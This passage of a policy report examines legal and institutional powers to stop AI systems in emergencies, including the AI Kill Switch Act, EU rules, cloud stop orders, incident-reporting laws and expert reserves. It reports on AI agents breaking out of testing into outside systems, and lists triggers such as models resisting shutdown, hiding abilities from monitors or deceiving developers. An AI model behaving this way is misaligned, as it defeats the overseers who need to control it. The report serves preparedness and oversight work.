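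Perez also reviewed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the most complete. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and officials can also order a suspension or recall. In South Korea, the head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service in serious cases or if its provider won't correct violations, though these rules mainly concern illegal content. Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

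Perez acknowledges that the review probably misses some AI laws, and it also leaves out general laws such as export controls. The review shows that legislators have written few powers specifically for stopping AI systems, but governments may still be able to stop a model under laws it doesn't cover.

### The European Union's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a risk. The Commission could therefore act on a dangerous test result before the model hurts anyone.

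This power covers only the European market, so Americans could keep using a model that the Commission had withdrawn. It may also be slow in a crisis, because companies have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type, and a cyberattack could be over by then.

The act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. These systems must have a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and organizations that use them must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. No public official has the power to press the button. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

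### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in Congress on July 23, would give the secretary of homeland security a direct power to stop a model. It would cover an AI system only if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and if a company offers it through a hosted service or similar connection and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore not yet cover a start-up whose first large model came out this year, however dangerous the model was.

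Covered companies would have to be able to cut off a user, end all access or shut the system down completely. The secretary could order such steps after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator hadn't intended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
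- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal its developer or operator hadn't intended.

The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Disobeying the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

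The bill probably wouldn't have authorized the June directive, because a bypass that had harmed nobody isn't on the list. It might not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, although Lieu's office announced the bill two days after OpenAI said its models were responsible. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents at the time. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could settle the question by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a test affects an outside system.

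Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Congress hasn't passed it. As introduced, the bill doesn't limit how long an order lasts or specify what a company must prove before restarting the system.

### Orders to cloud companies

If a stolen copy of a model is running on rented servers, the company renting them out can switch it off, and so can the data center's electricity supplier, but the developer can't.

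Perez describes six places where someone can interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Interrupting only one may not stop the agent or its effects. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's program, somebody can restart it elsewhere, and if the developer shuts off the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. None of the laws in Perez's survey lets officials order a stop at the chips, the power supply, or the servers that run an agent's program.

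He proposes an emergency power to make cloud companies and similar firms interrupt a specified activity when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would give reasons, expire after a short period unless officials renewed it, and state the conditions for restarting. Courts have issued comparable orders against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In the Waledac (2010) and Coreflood (2011) cases, they authorized measures to disrupt the botnets' infrastructure.

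The technology for stopping a whole data center already exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest readiness rating to monitoring and restriction at the data center level and its lowest to controls built into chips.

The harder problem is identifying which customer is running the AI system. A cloud company may see that someone has rented 200 servers without knowing which model is running on them. If officials can't identify the account, they may have to shut down a whole data center, which could also hold a hospital's records. An emergency power would work much better if cloud companies had already verified their largest customers' identities.

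### When the weights are public

All of these powers work better on a model that its developer hosts than on one whose weights anyone can download.

| Power | Model hosted by its developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Led to a worldwide withdrawal within hours in June 2026 | Little use, because export rules generally exempt freely published technology |
| EU AI Act | Can remove the model from the European market | Can end official distribution there, but existing copies remain |
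| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Can stop all use, but only after a listed incident | Doesn't cover a company that only publishes weights; might cover a large company that hosts the model |
| Order to cloud companies (a proposal) | Can work even if the developer refuses to cooperate | Can stop copies on rented servers, but not on private machines |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but others can run it on just a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download in a little over two hours. Even if every known user promised to delete the model, inspectors couldn't verify that no copies remained.

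A stop order for an open-weight model is therefore useful mainly before the weights are published, when the only evidence is likely to come from tests. Barnett would go further and prevent the training of such models altogether. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has developed plans for an international halt to AI development.

His argument is strongest for dangers that last. A published hacking model becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find, so after a release, speeding up patching would probably help more than tracking down copies of the model.

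### Stopping too late and stopping by mistake

Aviation shows how dangerous it can be to wait. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the planes keep flying, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March. China grounded the model the next day. The Federal Aviation Administration was the last major regulator to do so, two days after China, but it still acted before investigators had established the cause. From November 2020, airlines could fly the planes again once they had made the required fixes. Those conditions took time to set, but airlines knew exactly what they had to do to return a plane to service.

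An overly broad stop order can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for six months. A court objected that officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Drilling permits fell by about 71%, some rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

Stopping a system can be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec dealt with a fire on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, left its locomotive switched off. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Similarly, if officials cut off an AI agent halfway through replacing a hospital's passwords, doctors could lose access to patient records. A stop order should let an agent finish or undo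 its current step where that is safe, much as the aviation regulator let airborne planes land.

Axios reported that in June the withdrawal of Mythos 5 weakened the cyber defenses of American allies. Officials have to weigh this kind of loss against the harm attackers might do. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, officials hear that attackers may have found a serious bypass in a model that also protects hospitals. Withdrawing the model from everyone would stop the attackers from using it, but would cost hospitals and other users $40 million a day. Cutting off only unvetted users would reduce the loss to $4 million a day, but a few attackers would get through with stolen accounts.

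| Response | Daily cost | Daily damage prevented if the bypass is serious | Best choice if the chance of that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model running | None | None | Below about 1.3% |
| Cut off unvetted users | $4 million | $300 million | About 1.3% to 36% |
| Withdraw it from everyone | $40 million | $400 million | Above 36% |

Cutting off unvetted users is worthwhile even if the warning is probably false. Also withdrawing the model from vetted defenders costs another $36 million a day and prevents at most another $100 million in harm, so officials need much better evidence before doing so. If the attackers could cause far greater harm, such as by spreading a lethal virus, even a small chance of it could justify a complete stop.

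Officials also need a quick way to judge how serious a bypass is. After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same thing. But developers have a reason to score bypasses of their own models leniently, so a government testing office should check their scores.

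Such a check might take a day or two, so the first order could be narrow and expire after 72 hours unless the results justified extending it. Hospitals would still need a fallback in case officials had to withdraw the model completely. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June, a hospital that had already tested its security tools with an older Claude model could have switched to that model the same evening.

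## Lead agencies, response plans and emergency staff

Before officials can use these legal powers, someone in government has to learn of the danger, know who makes the decision, and have people who can carry it out. Institutions can support this by providing a way to detect trouble, a named decision-maker, a rehearsed plan, trained staff, and contacts outside government.

Britain's health service was poorly prepared when WannaCry, malicious software that locks computers and demands a ransom, hit it on May 12, 2017. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it with local hospitals. The National Audit Office, which scrutinizes British public spending, found that it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. Some organizations reported the attack to the local police. Many had shut down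 their email as a precaution, so staff shared news over WhatsApp on their own phones. A private security researcher largely halted the spread by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch.

### Where an incident report ends up

Developers usually hold the first evidence that an AI system is causing harm, so early detection depends heavily on what they have to report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event count:

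- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

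In the first three cases the harm has already happened. Only the fourth can give officials a warning.

The developer submits its report through an online portal at the state's cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Staff must review the report and may forward it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymized yearly summary. The law doesn't require officials to call the developer back, warn other companies or contain the problem. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but must work out for itself which authority is appropriate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists choices California faces in carrying out the law, including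 how to sort incident information by urgency.

The California law has two other provisions that could bring earlier warnings. Large developers must send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, normally every three months. The law also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and it lets them use a state hotline. This partly solves the problem in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, where worried employees didn't know whom to call.

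New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the statute, as published on the New York State Senate's website, that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office may share reports with other agencies at its discretion.

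In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code sets deadlines of two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

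| | California | New York, from 2027 | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Two or five days for some incidents, under the code |
| What the recipient must do | Review it and include it in a yearly summary | Include it in a yearly summary, starting in 2028 | Nothing by a fixed date |
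| What the recipient may do | Pass it on | Pass it on and write rules requiring more information | Investigate the model or restrict it in Europe |

The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems are stricter with officials, requiring a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving an incident report. But this duty will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply.

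### How the reporting laws fit the Hugging Face break-in

California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody had died or been injured, and the break-in had happened during a test.

The table shows when OpenAI's report would have been due under each of the three laws if they had all been in force and had covered the incident. It gives deadlines counted from the monitoring alert on June 27 and from July 19, when OpenAI says it discovered suspicious activity.

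| Time allowed | Due date, counting from June 27 | Due date, counting from July 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | June 30 | July 22 |
| Five days (EU code) | July 2 | July 24 |
| 15 days (California) | July 12 | August 3 |

The event that starts a reporting period matters more than the period's length. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. A report within 72 hours of the first alert would have given officials 11 days' notice of the intrusion, while a 15-day report could have arrived in the middle of it. If the reporting period had started on July 19, all three deadlines would have been too late to matter, because OpenAI publicly named its own models on July 21.

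*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 before it passed, asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This clearly describes the July break-in but fits the June alert less well, because the agents hadn't yet reached the internet and were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. A better rule would require a report whenever an agent gets into a system it has no permission to use, including the developer's own.

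California has since gone further. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On November 16, four months after the break-in, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over it (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Two days later, the state recommended wider incident reporting, externally verified plans for shutting down models, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

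The recommendations aren't law. If they became law, California could receive a warning and act on it. But the staff who read the reports would need the technical skill to judge whether a shutdown was justified, and a way to directly contact whoever could order it.

### A grid of scenarios and capabilities

If an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented cloud servers, someone would have to notice, one agency would have to take charge, and officials would need the legal power to cut the model off. Mengesha and colleagues developed a method for assessing what governments would need in many scenarios like this one, and tried it in summer 2026.

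They started with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each, they looked for scenarios that differed on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and ended up with 28 in total. They varied the scenarios to avoid a mistake in an older American planning exercise, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism.

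They then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing a model that people are already using. For every pairing of a capability with a scenario, a rater asks three questions:

1. Would the capability help meet a need in this scenario?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?

The rater also scores how effective the capability would be and how much harm it could do to others.

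The full grid has 1,820 pairings. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They judged that all but one of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, while biological and cyber emergencies could rely more on existing institutions.

Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in the widest range of scenarios, but they seldom ended the emergency. Mobilizing institutions would decisively change the outcome without causing severe harm to others in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

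These ratings are weak evidence for any particular ranking, because members of the research team made them without an outside panel and no government has yet done most of the things they rated. The team says it considers the results tentative. The conclusion that governments need to prepare is easier to believe, because it fits what happened in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for dealing with a bypass.

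The paper also suggests that a government with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". If a response needs 12 capabilities and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 work is 28%. But this calculation treats the response as a complete failure if any part fails. An agency that detects an escaped model but can't shut it down can still warn hospitals to disconnect vulnerable systems.

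Britain's National Capabilities Assessment is a suitable place to plan for AI emergencies. The 2026 assessment examined 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time officials had a team challenge the results. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the government hasn't named a body to work out which capabilities AI emergencies require across departments.

Other groups have planned for one kind of emergency in more depth. In 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organization RAND outlined a response plan for loss of control, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Preparing for AI security incidents*. The Centre had proposed in 2024 that the UK's technology department build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. A broad grid helps a government decide which plans to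 write and what to fund, but during an emergency, officials need a detailed plan for that specific emergency.

### Rehearsing the plan

Governments have published little about how well they perform in AI exercises. In June 2024 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. It ran a second that September and used both to write a voluntary playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and officials can share information about AI incidents. The playbook lists what companies should report and how, but it doesn't include how quickly the exercise participants found the right person to call or what they got wrong.

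Exercises can also identify problems that then go unfixed. From January to August 2019, the US health department led Crimson Contagion, a flu pandemic exercise involving 12 states. A draft report that October described confusion over federal agencies' responsibilities and warned that the department lacked sufficient legal powers to lead a response. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to FEMA.

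After each AI exercise, officials should assign someone to fix each failure by a deadline, then run that part again. Some of these tests would cost almost nothing. For example, an agency could call a developer's emergency number at 5 p.m. on a Friday (about when Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic), ask the developer to cut off a test account, and time how long that takes.

### Borrowing experts quickly

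Most people who understand frontier models well work outside government. O’Brien, Williams and colleagues studied how the US government could borrow them in a crisis, in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, O’Brien and colleagues found. Each of the three most promising routes also has a serious limitation:

- **Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments** let an agency share the cost of a borrowed expert with the expert's employer. They exclude for-profit companies, so they can't bring in staff from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.
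- **Expert and consultant appointments** can bring in company staff, but those people can't do work that regular employees already do.
- **Schedule A appointments** allow a wider range of work but no cost-sharing, so an engineer from industry might have to take a large pay cut.

Security clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get these clearances, which rules out many AI researchers who work in the United States. If officials start hiring on the first day of a cyberattack, the new experts will probably arrive after it is over. Agencies can reduce the problem by separating classified work from tasks that shouldn't normally require secret intelligence, such as repairing ordinary hospital software.

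The Defense Production Act already provides for a reserve of outside experts, the National Defense Executive Reserve. President Eisenhower created it in 1956 to train people from business and elsewhere for senior government jobs in an emergency. Under the 2012 executive order that now governs the reserve, any agency head can set up a unit, but the agency can activate it only after the secretary of homeland security determines in writing that an emergency exists. Brown found that no agency had a unit when COVID-19 arrived.

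The executive reserve would need changes to be useful in an AI emergency. It is meant for people who can take executive positions, but responding to an AI emergency would also take engineers who can read an agent's logs or get a model running on unfamiliar chips. The section of the DPA that authorizes the reserve is also due to expire on December 11, 2026.

O'Brien and colleagues propose an AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear its members beforehand, train them together and call them up for short periods, with job protections like those of military reservists. They suggest the corps could be placed in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

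A reserve would be much cheaper than a permanent staff of the same size. Suppose the government wants 200 specialists. Employing them full-time at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year. Paying them as reservists for ten days of training at $2,000 a day would cost $4 million, plus clearances and administration. These figures are invented, but the reserve would still be cheaper if its real cost were several times higher.

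The saving from using reservists is worthless if they can't come when called. During a large cyberattack, AI developers and hospitals would want to keep their best security engineers. The government could limit how many reservists it takes from one company and recruit more from universities, national laboratories and former employees of AI companies. It could also pay organizations a retainer to supply a team within hours, which O'Brien and colleagues call a "zero-hour" arrangement. One office should keep a list of who has promised what, to catch any contractor that promises the same team to several agencies.

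### Experts who own shares

Borrowed experts often have a financial interest in the decisions they help make. An engineer who owns $2 million of shares in one developer might advise on whether to shut down a rival's model. Federal law makes it a crime for government employees to take part substantially in matters that affect their own finances, unless an exception or waiver applies. Selling the shares would remove the conflict, but few engineers would do that for two weeks of government work, and some can't sell their shares yet.

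The US Army faced this issue in June 2025, when it appointed four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels. They came from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and critics pointed out that some of these companies sold products to the military. The Army said it would keep the officers away from decisions that could benefit their employers.

Keeping borrowed engineers out of decisions that affect their employers is harder in an AI emergency, because only a few companies make the most capable models and nearly every decision affects one of them. A practical compromise is to let these engineers explain the evidence and fix systems, while permanent officials with no shares in AI companies decide which models to restrict. Government lawyers could write most of the conflict-of-interest waivers when people join the reserve. If each waiver listed the permitted tasks, engineers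 would also know when to withdraw from a discussion.

### China's four phases

China has a more uniform emergency system than the United States. Zhang and colleagues explain that its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. The same sequence covers earthquakes, industrial accidents and epidemics, so officials don't need a new structure for each threat.

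AI now has a place in this system. In February 2025 China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that provide generative AI services. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of what goes into and comes out of a model. It also applies the four phases to AI:

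| Phase | What the guidance expects of an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in emergency measures before an incident |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch continuously for signs of trouble |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly on an emergency |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how well it responded |

The guidance is more specific about incidents than most American rules, but Zhang and colleagues consider China's system underdeveloped for catastrophic risks. China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require frontier developers to test for catastrophic dangers and commit beforehand to specific safety measures for models that cross a threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has reportedly tested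 its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it hasn't published the results.

A clear national structure doesn't ensure that national officials learn of an emergency. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to national officials. In December 2019, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials instead, and the national authorities reportedly learned of the new coronavirus from documents leaked online. An AI company that feared punishment might also report late. The EU's code tries to reduce this fear by not treating an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. Chinese and American regulators could adopt the same principle.

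### Incident channels between countries

An AI agent that escapes in one country can rent servers in another within minutes, so officials may need help from governments they don't normally trust. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

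Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might think the US government had attacked them. US officials could quickly call to say that it was an accident and explain how to block the agent. The Chinese officials might not believe them, because a government that had launched a real attack could say the same thing. The US officials would be more convincing if they shared technical evidence that Chinese engineers could check, such as the addresses of the servers the agent was using.

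A channel between the United States and China for AI emergencies is useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two countries' defense chiefs. An AI channel should have technical staff on duty at both ends, and the two governments should test it regularly, including when relations are bad.

Governments would also need escalation criteria, meaning agreed tests for when an incident is serious enough to report abroad. Public health offers a good model. Under the International Health Regulations, a country has 48 hours to assess a worrying outbreak. It must then notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

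1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The tests in an AI version could be whether the harm is serious, whether the system behaved unexpectedly, whether the incident could affect other countries, and whether one country can contain it alone. The Hugging Face break-in would have met the second and third tests, so it would have required a call even though the damage was limited.

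Even with good criteria for reporting, governments have reasons to keep quiet. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that reports the theft of a model's weights might similarly face new export controls or an embarrassing investigation. Countries would be more willing to report if others promised to send help first and to keep some details secret.

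Governments usually build these relationships too late. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the British think tank Chatham House found that countries built their response networks for the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 while each was under way. In December 2007, for example, the US Federal Reserve began lending dollars to the European and Swiss central banks so that they could supply banks in their own countries. By late 2008 it had similar arrangements with 14 central banks, and in 2013 it and five other central banks made their arrangements permanent.

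Three famous crises can't show how often this happens, because a network that works well may stop a problem before it becomes famous. But they suggest that officials can build a network quickly when they already know and trust each other, as central bankers did. AI officials have had much less time to build such relationships abroad. Exchanging emergency scenarios would be an easy way to start, because countries can discuss a fictional AI escape without revealing secrets about a real model.

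### One lead agency or several

In the United States, responsibility for an AI emergency is spread across many agencies. Commerce tests models and controls exports, Homeland Security protects critical infrastructure, the FBI investigates hacking, and Energy manages power emergencies. Wasil noted in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that it was unclear under President Biden's AI order which agency, if any, was responsible for the risk of an AI system escaping human control. He suggested copying features of the White House pandemic office, which Congress created after COVID-19 to clarify agencies' roles, run drills and advise the president directly.

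If a single agency led the response, developers would know whom to call, and one official could settle conflicts such as one between a stop order and a hospital's need for the model. An official responsible for the whole emergency would also have had more reason than the Commerce Department to exempt defenders from the June 2026 export-control order.

No single agency knows enough to handle every AI emergency. Responding to a biological attack requires doctors and laboratories, while responding to a theft of model weights requires investigators who can trace the thieves. A single agency may also overlook a warning that another would have taken seriously. Merging agencies to create a stronger leader can backfire too. Congress put FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003, then restored some of FEMA's independence after its poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

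Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution in advance for each type of crisis. American cyber policy already does something similar. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI leads the investigation of a major cyberattack, the Department of Homeland Security leads assistance to the victims, and the intelligence agencies have their own coordinator. The table applies this approach to AI. The lead institutions listed are suggestions, based on which ones already have the relevant staff.

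| Emergency | Suggested lead | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven attack on hospitals | CISA | Model access from developers and priority orders from Commerce |
| Theft of model weights | FBI | Customer records from cloud companies |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Health department | Technical evidence from the developer |
| Model that escapes its developer's control | Homeland Security | Testers from Commerce and a legal power to stop the model |

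The last case is the least settled. Commerce has the federal government's main office for testing frontier models, but that office can't order a shutdown. Homeland Security has emergency staff and contacts with infrastructure companies, but it couldn't directly stop an American company's model without the AI Kill Switch Act or a similar law.

Many emergencies would also change type. For example, someone could steal model weights and use them to attack hospitals the next day. A small White House office could decide when to transfer the lead between agencies, which would keep their own powers and experts. The office could also run one emergency number for developers, so an engineer with an urgent warning wouldn't have to work out which agency was in charge.

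Creating such an office is easier than keeping it ready. By mid-2025 the Trump administration had left the White House pandemic office with almost no staff, although the law that created it was still in force. Congress could make such neglect harder to hide by requiring an AI emergency office to report every year how many people work there, when it last called each frontier developer's emergency number, and how long the developer took to answer.

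## Expiry dates, courts and the misuse of emergency powers

If an AI emergency office had standing power to redirect or shut down models, it could act within hours. It could also use that power when there was no emergency. The argument for limiting such powers without abolishing them has four steps:

1. Officials respond faster with a broad power they already have than with one they must request from the legislature during a crisis.
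2. A broad power that is always available tempts officials to use it for ordinary policy.
3. Misuse harms people directly, and it makes legislators and companies less willing to support the power when a real emergency comes.
4. So a government should keep broad powers but limit them in ways that don't slow the first response.

The first premise is true, but legislatures can move quickly when the danger is obvious. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. That is still too slow for a cyberattack that may be over in a week, and legislators can't carefully examine a law they have to write that fast. The second premise depends on how governments behave, and the Defense Production Act provides 76 years of evidence.

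### How the Defense Production Act widened

In 1950 Congress gave President Truman very broad powers but required him to seek renewal every year. According to Bell's *Defense Production Act 1950-2020*, Congress altered and limited those powers even during the Korean War. The compulsory powers have shrunk since then, but presidents can use those that remain for more purposes. Congress added energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

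Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act's broader scope. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, President Clinton ordered natural gas companies to keep supplying a utility that was close to bankruptcy, and President Bush briefly continued the order. President Biden used the act in 2022 for solar panels and heat pumps. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that these administrations and others have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favor.

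Congress is responsible for much of the Defense Production Act's breadth. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, points out that the act itself treats renewable energy as a defense concern, so Biden's solar program had more support in the text than its critics allowed. If one party expands a power for its own projects, the other party can use the expanded power when it next wins office.

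The 2023 reporting requirement for AI developers drew the same objection. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that it made the executive branch a gatekeeper for AI, and questioned whether the dangers behind it were feasible. As evidence, it cited an unclaimed $5 million prize for a model that could match a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad. AI models reached that standard in 2025. The objection to gatekeeping doesn't depend on how capable AI is, and it may still be right. But if Congress had limited the act to dangers it considered realistic in 2023, it would have excluded some that officials were dealing with in 2026.

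### The energy projects of 2026

The $1 billion that Congress provided for the act in July 2025 came with almost no instructions. More detailed directions could have broken the budget rules for that kind of bill, Roll Call reported, but the White House and Republican lawmakers had fossil-fuel projects in mind. Several announcements followed in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections:

- **New York:** The administration offered $42 million for the Constitution Pipeline, a 125-mile gas line that state officials had opposed. Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican in a toss-up race, joined two cabinet secretaries for the announcement.
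- **Virginia:** A Republican congressman whom analysts considered potentially vulnerable attended the announcement of the power-line project there.
- **Texas:** Vice President Vance announced support for a refinery in Tyler while he was in the state campaigning for the Republican candidate in a toss-up Senate race. He gave no amount.

The administration argues that the armed forces and American allies need reliable energy. In April President Trump formally found that natural gas capacity was "critical to sustaining United States defense operations", and a separate finding covered transformers and transmission lines. Vance said more fuel would help supply the military and lower transport costs. Experts consulted for CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) were skeptical about the effect on prices.

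The timing and the guest lists don't prove that officials chose the projects for political reasons, though they look bad. Politicians of every party like to attend announcements in their districts, and gas and coal projects are often in places that vote Republican. The department also set aside up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in Oakland, California, which votes Democratic. A list of rejected projects, with the reasons, would be much better evidence either way.

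The legal objection is weaker than the political one. Title III exists to build capacity before a crisis, so a power line that takes two years to finish isn't an abuse of it merely because nobody has declared an emergency. R Street's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* argues more broadly that opportunistic use of the act rewards political connections over productivity. Such use also hurts preparedness, because the New York, Virginia and Oakland projects and the coal-plant upgrades could together take up to $592 million of the $1 billion, which officials then couldn't spend on backup equipment for hospitals.

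### A narrower trigger

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would narrow the conditions for using Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president could use priority orders only to address a national emergency that he has declared, a natural disaster declared under the Stafford Act, or a public health emergency declared by the health secretary. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

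In an AI-driven attack on hospitals, the second and third conditions would probably not be met, since a cyberattack is neither a natural disaster nor a disease. The president would have to declare a national emergency or rely on one already in force. He can sign a declaration in an afternoon, so the delay would be short if the White House was paying attention. It could be much longer if the warning was technical and the evidence disputed, because an agency official could no longer act alone under a delegated power.

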